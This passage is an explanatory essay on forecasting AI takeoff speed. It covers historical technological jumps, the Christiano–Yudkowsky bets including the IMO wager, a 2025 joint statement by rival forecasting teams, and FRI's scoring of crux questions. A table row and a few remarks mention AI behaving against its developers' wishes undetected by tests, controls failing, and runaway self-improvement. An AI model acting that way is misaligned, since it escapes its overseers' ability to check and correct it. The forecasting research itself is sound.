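*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) gives two reasons for the jump. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so inventors could not start with a weak version and improve it. A commenter objected that very weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing an American one equal to about 10 tons of TNT. Another replied that such a weapon could still be very powerful for its weight. The difference in energy per kilogram is therefore the less disputed of the two reasons.

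### Electrification in 1899

Electricity transformed factories without a comparable jump. Electric light bulbs existed by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. In 1899, only 3% of US homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David reported in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Factories were half electrified in the early 1920s. By 1930, electricity supplied 80% of manufacturing power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

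*The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that owners had no reason to scrap factories that still worked. They had designed these buildings around water or steam power, and replacing them early would have lost money.

A simple trend would have misled an observer here too. A straight line from almost nothing in 1881 to 5% in 1899 reaches only about 11% in 1921, when the true figure was near half. With no readings between 1899 and 1921, AI Impacts' formula would count this as a jump of about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, although the change took more than two decades. So it matters whether the earlier data are good enough to make a jump robust.

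*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, by David and Wright, connects electrification to the surge in American productivity in the 1920s, which ended the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the forty years before the surge, but the case also shows that a technology can spread gradually and still eventually speed up productivity growth.

### Which technologies resemble AI

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued online about which of these histories AI would repeat. Christiano expected AI to develop like early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes or solar panels, and told Yudkowsky, "you are saying: AI will be like nuclear weapons." Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' plane was as good a comparison as the bomb. But he expected AI to be unlike any of these technologies, and worried about it more than about them for that reason.

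They both put part of their disagreement down to Yudkowsky thinking of inventions, devices that suddenly work, while Christiano was thinking of industries, in which many people improve a product over years. Christiano argued that inventions start small and have to improve a lot before they matter, and by then they have become industries. He thought the Go program AlphaGo and its successors had leapt ahead, by about ten years on his best guess, because hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before. If so, jumps in AI should become rarer as more people and money go into it.

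Rob Bensinger, who joined a later part of the discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, asked how the history of bridges was relevant. There may be an undiscovered, efficient method for human-level scientific reasoning, he said, and whether it exists is a fact about computation that we can't infer from the lengths of bridges. Carl Shulman replied that the record covers a vast number of ideas in many fields, including computer science, and that single ideas have very rarely produced enormous gains. Predicting that such an idea will arrive just as AI starts to improve itself, he argued, adds a second unlikely event to the forecast.

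Shulman still expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI contributed to its own improvement. The historical record is good evidence against a single idea causing a giant leap, but it is weaker evidence against this kind of acceleration, because people did the research that improved bridges, ships and solar panels.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes how Yudkowsky also appeals to the emergence of humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. That second step took about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year, though the essay describes the comparison as forced.

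Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain in those abilities. He argued that AI companies do pursue useful abilities, and would already have made any easy change that improved their products tenfold. Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability, but did not think this made it gradual. Human evolution is also a single example, so it cannot show how often gains in intelligence come suddenly.

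People can trade comparisons like these indefinitely, which the essay calls "reference class tennis". Its joking examples are that AI will be slow because computers have hard cases, like turtles, or fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues more seriously, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that gradual effects alone do not put AI in the same class as past technologies.

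A comparison is more useful if the two cases share a cause. Planes needed enough range before their speed could affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. Similarly, AI's speed cannot have its full effect on research while people still do some of the steps. Electrification is a better guide where firms must replace buildings or retrain people before they can gain much from AI. Both causes may apply at once, in different parts of the economy.

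### Smooth on which measure?

Whether an invention counts as a sudden advance depends on what people measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the costs of early nuclear bombs and ordinary explosives in 2014 dollars. Each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average cost including development was $111,000 per ton. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, so the bombs brought no clear progress in energy per dollar.

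The comparison is rough, since the price of TNT leaves out the cost of the rest of the bomb and of delivering it. Grace (2015) notes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that a nuclear attack needs one plane where a conventional one needs many, so the cost of delivering an explosion may have fallen abruptly.

Christiano had used a graph of Go programs, and Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs look back and pick a measure that makes events seem predictable. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so nobody had chosen it to make AlphaGo look ordinary.

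The objection is stronger for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a program predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have said beforehand which level of perplexity would make a model useful. People could have predicted GPT-3's perplexity from the trend, but they cared about what the model could do, and they didn't know how to infer that from perplexity.

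Christiano responded by inviting Yudkowsky to name something he did care about, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and said he would predict gradual change in that as well. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep such figures low until very late. They found it so hard to agree on bets partly because they disagreed about measures.

Cotra suggested a rule for choosing a measure in advance. She said Christiano's view predicts smooth progress in things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and not in things like the height of a flight. AI Impacts found 32 large jumps in 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, and none in six trends closer to what the product was for. This fits the rule, but six trends are very few.

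Naming the measure beforehand also guards against finding jumps by accident. AI Impacts' trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, a single measure has about a 1% chance of such a jump in ten years. If someone watches twenty independent measures and reports whichever one jumps, the chance is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

The forecaster should also state what shape of curve they expect, because the same measurement can be 400 years ahead of one curve and 11 years ahead of another, as it was for the steamship Great Eastern.

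This has a drawback, because the break may come in something that nobody thought to measure. Christiano also predicted how he and Yudkowsky would argue about such a case. Yudkowsky would point to a surprising new application, Christiano would reply with a trend drawn afterwards, and Yudkowsky would object, "you can't make up the trend in retrospect!" Christiano's defence was that nobody had tracked such things because they were not yet worth much. That may be true, but an explanation given afterwards is not a successful prediction.

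### The base rate

About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied had a large, robust jump at some point. AI Impacts treats this figure as something like an upper limit for technology in general, because it had gone looking for jumps.

Nuño Sempere tried to reduce this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps, and read briefly about each. He judged that 12 had made a big jump, including radar, aviation and printing. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. He estimated that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1% chance of jumping in any given year, so the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year.

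That matches AI Impacts' yearly figure but only weakly supports it, because Sempere relied on quick personal judgements and borrowed AI Impacts' definition. The data may also leave out some jumps. AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices after the printing press as robust because the earlier prices were too uncertain, and Sempere thought this standard excluded real jumps.

A chance of 0.1% a year is about 1% over a decade, or odds of 99 to 1 against. Someone who started with those odds would need between six and seven bits of evidence to consider a jump as likely as not. For AI, Sempere raised the figures to a 30% chance that it ever jumps and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, though he admitted he had no principled method for this. His figures imply a chance of about 5% over a decade, so someone who started there would need only a little over four bits.

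These odds are for a jump of a hundred years, but AI could change the world without one that large. If a measure of AI's ability doubles every seven months, even a ten-year jump would multiply it by more than 130,000 at once. AI 2027 forecasts acceleration rather than a sudden jump, so how often earlier trends changed pace is more relevant.

Grace found a fairly sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a jump. After the jump in superconductors, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Changes of pace therefore seem less exceptional than large jumps, and a jump may be a sign that more fast progress is coming. But Grace made this count at a glance, from the same selected trends, some of which cover centuries. The count is a reason to assume at first that acceleration is more likely than a jump, but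 it doesn't show how much more likely it is in any particular decade.

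## Asking each side what it expects: the 2021 and 2025 attempts

The history of technology does not settle the dispute, but people on each side can predict what will happen next, and others can then check those predictions.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson first debated this question at length in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could improve its own program and quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected many groups to make many small improvements, with none getting far ahead. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that events since the debate had supported his view more than Hanson's. One reader objected that this was not a forecasting record, because nobody had agreed beforehand which events would support which view. Another replied that people judge the chemist Linus Pauling by his discoveries and by his bad arguments for vitamin C, though he put probabilities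 on neither. That is a fair way to judge a person, but it helps less in choosing between two views when both sides think the same events support them.

In their 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to set out what each of them expected. Both think AI will break with the pattern of earlier technologies. Christiano expects a steep but smooth acceleration that would show up in economic figures, while Yudkowsky expects the economy to carry on much as usual until AI passes some threshold. Evidence that favours one of them over the other therefore bears mainly on what a break would look like, and only indirectly on whether one will happen.

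### An offer to bet on anything

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He was tired of hearing that AlphaGo and GPT-3 should have surprised people who think as he does. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's predictions proved about as good as his own where they differed.

Yudkowsky doubted that he and Christiano would find short-term predictions on which they differed. He described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Until then, both would extrapolate existing trends, and predictions they share are not evidence for either view.

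Christiano accepted that he and Yudkowsky might agree about the near future. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky could not point out in five years how much the world looked as he had predicted. Christiano believed that his expectations about AI came from a general picture of how technology improves, which should also make him better at everyday forecasts. If Yudkowsky's expectations had no bearing on everyday forecasts, everyday events could not support them.

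Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano simply publish his forecasts for the next five years and collect the credit if they came true. Christiano answered that he needed something to compare them with. If he listed twenty surprising events and two of them happened, he would learn nothing about Yudkowsky's view without knowing how many Yudkowsky had expected. He wanted something like five events to which Yudkowsky gave 20% each and he gave 5%. If the events were independent and none happened, the likelihood ratio in his favour would be

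(0.95 ÷ 0.80)^5 = 2.4

or a little over one bit.

Cotra proposed that Yudkowsky and Christiano take a basket of AI tests, extend the trend that links a model's size to its score, and bet on how many tests would break upwards within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected this to fail too. He thought his theory implied more frequent breaks than Christiano's, but both men would look up how often trends had broken in the past and set their numbers to match. He remarked that betting would be easier if neither could see the graphs and each knew only the values for 2010 and 2011. Any test of the two views has the same difficulty, because sensible forecasters use data to correct their theories' predictions, and the corrected forecasts differ less than the theories do.

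### Knowing the destination but not the route

Yudkowsky also argued that someone can foresee the end of a process without being able to foresee the steps towards it. One of his defenders compared this to space travel, saying that someone who knew enough physics could predict that people would one day send a probe to the Moon, but not when, or what rockets would do in the next five years.

Yudkowsky's own example was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, shrinking by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the reaction grows by about the same factor. A tiny change in design therefore changes the output enormously, and a forecaster who watched only the output would get little warning.

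Physicists had tested their laws on many other things before anyone applied them to rockets or reactors. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who held a parallel series of discussions with Yudkowsky, pressed him for tests of this kind, asking what he had predicted in advance between 2008 and 2015. They also disagreed about whether expected utility theory, the mathematics of consistent choice that Yudkowsky uses in reasoning about powerful AI, had made non-trivial predictions. Yudkowsky leaned towards thinking it had, and Ngo leaned the other way. A reader then used the theory to predict how bacteria manage energy, amino acids and other resources. The reader had seen no data on this, so it counted as an advance prediction. Confirming it would support the theory but would be very weak evidence about how fast AI will improve.

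Yudkowsky did accept the principle when it counted against his own view. He treated GPT-3's abilities as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's, because Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had made something like an advance prediction of them.

A later critic concluded that Yudkowsky's view implies either no near-term predictions beyond the obvious ones or only predictions that are hard to bet on. The defender replied that Yudkowsky had never claimed to know what path AI development would take. Both could be right. A view can be true without helping its holder forecast the next five years better than others, but then other people have to judge it by its arguments.

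### Signs of one future or the other

Yudkowsky next tried working backwards from the two endings, asking which events would fit one story better than the other. Several would have favoured Christiano. If a company invested more than $50 billion in a single model, Yudkowsky would think the world a little more like the one Christiano described. He would concede a great deal if that investment reached $10 trillion, or if fairly good programmers ordinarily earned $20 million a year.

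Another such sign was a doubling of world output within four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. In Yudkowsky's main forecast, growth stayed at about 5% a year until the catastrophe.

None of these signs had a deadline, and Yudkowsky pointed out that they could support Christiano's view but not his own. Christiano later estimated about a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end.

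Yudkowsky suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as a sign that the future he expected was arriving. Such a proof would make little money, so it was not part of Christiano's economic account. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that it would come before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%, but Yudkowsky would not commit even to 80% until somebody had estimated when growth might reach 7% without much help from AI. When they next spoke, Christiano said he would not be very surprised if the proof came first.

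On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. World output is growing far more slowly than 7% a year. If Yudkowsky had settled on 80%, the result would favour his forecast by 2.4 to one. But he never settled on a figure, and the two men had not agreed whether a proof by a mathematician working with AI would count.

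They came closest to a general test in discussing the size of single advances. Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, a clever idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Christiano checked the original paper, which reported cutting the computing needed for translation by a factor of roughly 10 for English to French and 100 for English to German. He counted this as evidence against his view, but thought that such gains were shrinking as the field grew. He said it would count significantly against him if DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation the following year with a tenth of the computing.

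Yudkowsky expected more advances as large as the transformer, so the two sides had finally found a near-term disagreement, but they did not bet on it. Outsiders can't easily measure such an advance. Companies have little reason to reproduce an old result just to show that it now takes less computing, and when a new system does better on a larger budget, it is hard to separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the money.

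Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about how long an AI system would need to reach runaway self-improvement without human help, which nobody could measure. Christiano guessed that this time halves every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on his guess AI that needs two years would exist about 13 years before AI that needs two hours. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be much shorter. He also doubted that GPT-3 would ever get there, even with a billion times longer to think, and Christiano agreed, so they had no early measurements from which to plot a trend.

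### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, in the comments on their published discussions, the two men found one disagreement to which they could attach numbers and a deadline. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students, in which about the top 8% win gold. Yudkowsky said that he would not be surprised if AI won gold in 2024. Christiano gave this a chance of about 1%, soon raised that to 2%, and put the chance by the end of 2025 at under 4%. After checking how often four solved problems had been enough for gold in past contests, he raised his end-of-2025 estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky doubled the 8% then shown on the forecasting site Metaculus to get an estimate of at least 16%.

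Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest won gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under time limits and other set conditions. Christiano took Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, so a gold would favour Yudkowsky by

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

which is one bit. No gold would favour Christiano by

0.92 ÷ 0.84 = 1.095

which is about 0.13 bits. He would have had to win nearly eight such bets to make up for losing one.

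A reader thought that even one bit was too much, and suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead of 2. Christiano largely agreed. He and Yudkowsky had thought about the question for only a few hours, so the bet partly tested how well they had used that time. Another reader believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of a gold above 16%. If so, a gold would show that Christiano had been too pessimistic about AI in mathematics, but it would be little evidence for Yudkowsky's view of the future in particular.

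The medal was also an unreliable measure of general ability. A former Olympiad medallist who had sat on the jury of a similar contest warned that a narrow program could win gold in a year when the problems happened to suit it. In 2015, for example, a program built for certain kinds of problem might have solved five of the six.

Christiano wrote down in advance how his views would change if AI won gold. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, might rise from 25% to 40%. His probability of a hard (very rapid) takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3, so the gold would be about one bit of evidence for each. His views would change less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem.

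He also said that a gold would be weak evidence about whether trends usually continue, because automated theorem proving had hardly any trend to extend. He thought it would also be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people have invested, because few had invested in this one.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental language models had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. Google's systems had already solved four problems in 2024, enough for silver. An online prediction market on the bet had reached 69% before the 2025 announcements and rose to 93% after them.

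Christiano had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. He normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but he would count problem 3 if it was about combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, and problem 6 was algebra. This exception applied in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6, an algebra problem that almost no contestant solved, but failed on problem 3, a combinatorics problem. It also took several days, far longer than contestants get. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither company's model solved it, so the event Christiano thought 4% likely did not happen. This does not favor him over Yudkowsky, who had given no figure for it, but by Christiano's own rule he should conclude less from the gold.

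Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold taught little about AI's progress. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The five problems the models solved were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 by that May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The contest therefore had no problem of the right difficulty to reveal a new ability. Epoch AI was more impressed by the models' reliability, since each had a single attempt and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

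The ratings support this argument, but Epoch AI had expected less of the models. Before the contest, it gave a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. It also wrote that solving either problem would at least be a leap forward in writing proofs. The models solved problem 3, which turned out to be unusually easy for its position.

Epoch AI also compared the result with what AI could do a few months earlier, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021. Christiano's median guess then was that in five years AI would solve about 10% of a broad selection of Olympiad-style problems. Compared with that guess, five out of six was a large surprise.

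It also mattered when an AI won gold. One contributor to *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* would have expected transformative AI well before 2030 if the gold had come in 2023. But under the bet's terms, Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit for a gold in the last permitted year, the same as he would have earned for one in the first.

### What eight bets would have shown

Christiano had wanted a larger set of bets, and had estimated what eight might show. Suppose he gives each of eight independent events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none of them happens, the likelihood ratio in Christiano's favour is

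(0.96 ÷ 0.88)^8 = 2.0

If exactly one happens, the ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is

(0.12 ÷ 0.04) × (0.88 ÷ 0.96)^7 = 1.6

which Christiano had estimated at roughly 1.5. Two events would favour Yudkowsky by 5.3 to one. If no event ever happened, it would take 27 such bets to favour Christiano by ten to one.

Real questions about AI would rarely be independent, since one year of fast progress could decide several of them at once, so eight bets would provide less evidence than the multiplication suggests. Eight bets could also be hard to find, since Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent many hours finding one.

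### Two days in July 2025

The 2025 attempt brought together people who disagree about whether there will be a break at all. Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where they were surprised to find no strong disagreement about the near future. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher who also attended, then wrote the first draft of a joint statement. The two teams revised it until it represented their views, and Asterisk published it that November.

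Most of the joint forecasts cover the years up to 2029, but AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 have already cast doubt on the forecast about new science. The teams often agreed on what would happen but disagreed about what it would mean or what would follow.

| Joint forecast | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system may outscore the best humans on every ability test cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. | Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores say little about how easily AI can do the real work, and expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 team thinks the gap is smaller. |
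| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unreliable at simple tasks such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. | The AI 2027 team expects developers to fix such failures, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year, people will still do most jobs and AI will not independently discover new science. | The AI 2027 team only barely agrees. Its three members' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. |
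| AI will matter at least as much as the internet. | The AI 2027 team expects AI more important than any earlier technology to follow very rapidly. |
| On the current path, AI systems will continue to behave in ways their developers do not want, and tests will often miss it. | The AI 2027 team expects other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in them. |

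Some of this agreement depends on loose wording. Almost any outcome fits a forecast that something is "possible", and "probably" can mean any chance above 50%. Suppose Kokotajlo, whose median date was 2030, gave strong AGI a 35% chance of arriving before 2029, while Kapoor gave it 1%. They could both sign a statement that it would probably not arrive by then. But if it did arrive, the evidence would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by 35 to one, and if it did not, the evidence would favour Kapoor's by

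0.99 ÷ 0.65 = 1.5

to one. The percentages are invented, but people who look only for strongly held disagreements can easily overlook one like this, because both sides expect the same outcome.

The two teams said in the statement that they were still working together on metrics to distinguish the two futures. A year later, the AI 2027 team used a measurement from METR, an organization that is part of neither team, as the basis for its main estimate of AI's effect on research.

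A reader of the statement asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and suggested some possibilities, such as AI learning to book complicated travel from ten examples instead of ten thousand. This would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to need long experience in the real world. The reader also asked the AI 2027 team what would happen if AI did 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research while humans still supplied the creative ideas. That result would distinguish the two sides less well, because both had already agreed that partial automation would speed up research only moderately.

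## Measuring how far a question could change minds

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent many hours finding one bet, and the two teams of 2025 were still looking for measurements that could distinguish their predicted futures when they finished their joint statement. Both pairs relied on their own judgement to decide which questions were worth asking. Between the two attempts, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed two scores for comparing questions. The value of information (VOI) measures how far one person should expect the answer to a question to move their forecast. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts, on average.

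FRI developed the scores for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022) had pointed out that forecasters of such risks get feedback slowly and struggle to find short-term proxies for the long-run outcome. A good proxy is a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. The scores can be calculated the same way for any distant outcome, including AI breaking with the pattern of earlier technologies.

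### Scoring a question for one person

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) explains how FRI calculates both scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to U, the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for at least a million years. The forecaster also gives a 20% chance to C, an earlier event that would reassure her. She will lower her forecast of U to 6.2% if C happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't.

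Her two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average back to her present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged 30%, she would already be expecting to become more worried, and she should raise her forecast now. One sceptic in FRI's study noticed this. The sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and so multiplied it by ten on the spot. FRI also uses the rule to save its participants work. It asks for the first three numbers and calculates the fourth:

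(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) ÷ 0.8 = 29.7%

The next step is to measure the size of each change. FRI uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability forecasts are. For a new forecast x and an old forecast y, using logarithms to base 10, it is

KL(x, y) = x × log(x ÷ y) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x) ÷ (1 − y))

The KL divergence comes from a common way of scoring forecasts, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is the amount by which the new forecast will outscore the old one, on average, if the new one is right. A move from 25% to 6.2% has a KL divergence of 0.0536, and a move from 25% to 29.7% has one of 0.0025.

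VOI is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

For this forecaster it is

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

That number means little by itself, so FRI compares it with the VOI of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That knowledge would move her forecast to 100% or 0%, giving a VOI of 0.244. The VOI of her crux is about 5% of that.

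Now take a sceptic who gives the catastrophe a 1% chance and also has a crux with a probability of 20%. The sceptic will move to 3.37% if it happens and to 0.41% if it doesn't. These average back to the start as well, apart from rounding:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1.002%

The sceptic's VOI is only 0.0023, less than a fifth of the concerned forecaster's. But the sceptic is already 99% sure, so even learning the outcome for certain would be worth only 0.0243. The crux therefore provides about 9.5% of that maximum. FRI made up these two examples to match typical participants in its study. The best single question was worth 5.29% of the maximum for the typical concerned participant and 9.53% for the typical sceptic.

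FRI chose a logarithmic measure because many of its participants gave very low probabilities, and it thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. VOI also depends on how likely the event is. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first, but gave that only a 0.25% chance. FRI calls such events red flags. They are worth watching for, but a forecaster who doesn't expect to see one will expect to learn very little from the question.

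### Scoring a question for two people

VOD applies the same measure to a pair. For forecasts a and b, FRI adds up the divergence in both directions:

J(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

This is what each person would gain in score by switching to the other's forecast if the other was right. The pair may also disagree about how likely the crux is, so FRI combines their two probabilities. It turns each into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability, p. Then

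VOD = J now − [p × J if C + (1 − p) × J if not C]

A positive score means the two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and FRI calls the question a convergent crux. A negative score means they should expect to disagree more, and the question is a divergent crux.

A question can teach two people a lot without bringing them any closer. Suppose the concerned forecaster and the sceptic above had the same crux in mind. If it happens, they move to 6.2% and 3.37%, and a gap of 24 percentage points shrinks to 2.8. If it doesn't, they move to 29.7% and 0.41%, and the gap grows to 29.3. The average gap is

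0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 = 24.0

which is where they started. On FRI's logarithmic scale the result is worse, because 29.7% is more than seventy times 0.41%. The VOD is −0.108, so they should expect their disagreement to grow by about 30%.

The VOD cannot be above zero for any question to which two people give the same probability. Each person's future forecasts will, on average, equal their present one, so the gap between their forecasts cannot shrink on average. Two people can expect an answer to bring them together only if they disagree about what the answer will be. Larsen and Kapoor found no strong disagreement about the near future in 2025, so they could hardly have found a strong convergent crux there.

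Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a nearly perfect question. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. Both put the risk at 90% if AI brings explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Because they disagree only about whether the growth will happen, either answer would leave them in close agreement. The question's VOD is 99.3% of the maximum.

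### Conditional trees

The scores can only rank questions that someone has already thought of. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of getting questions from experts. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events in which each connection shows how much one event would raise or lower the chance of the final outcome. In their illustration, vaccination halves a person's chance of infection, and exposure to the disease then multiplies it by 3.5, so a vaccinated person who has been exposed has 1.75 times the risk of someone whose vaccination status and exposure are unknown.

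The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by, say, 2030 and would substantially change that estimate. Assuming that event had happened, the interviewee named the next sign to look for by 2050, and then another by 2070, giving a new estimate of the risk at each step. FRI offered $1,000 for ideas that led to the most valuable questions.

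A team of writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts of extinction. FRI used these estimates to calculate the VOI.

The same eight people rated the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. FRI compared these with 13 of its own questions, nine of which scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the trees averaged nine times the VOI of the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they averaged eleven times the VOI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

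A p-value of .025 means that if the two kinds of question were equally informative, a difference this large would turn up by chance about once in forty tries. That is reasonable evidence that these eight people found the tree questions more informative. The figure of nine is imprecise, because one or two unusual responses can greatly shift the average of eight people's answers. The raters were also all fairly sceptical about extinction. The experts put more value on questions about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

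The popular questions were also a weak baseline, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had written these to predict human extinction. The best of them, about whether researchers will find a way to align superhuman AI, scored 0.28% of the maximum. The best tree question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people failing to respond effectively, scored 6.34%, which still leaves nearly all of the raters' uncertainty in place.

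The method changed what people asked about. Concrete harms from AI made up 7% of the topics in a larger set of platform questions and 20% in the tree questions, while faster AI progress fell from 48% to 36%. The method was also slow and expensive, and FRI now suggests shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together and try to agree beforehand on what evidence should change their minds. FRI ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, because experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The journal Risk Analysis published a version of the study in 2025 as *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*.

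FRI recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. To find them, it first sought recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

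The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. They and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four questions for more careful forecasts of about an hour each.

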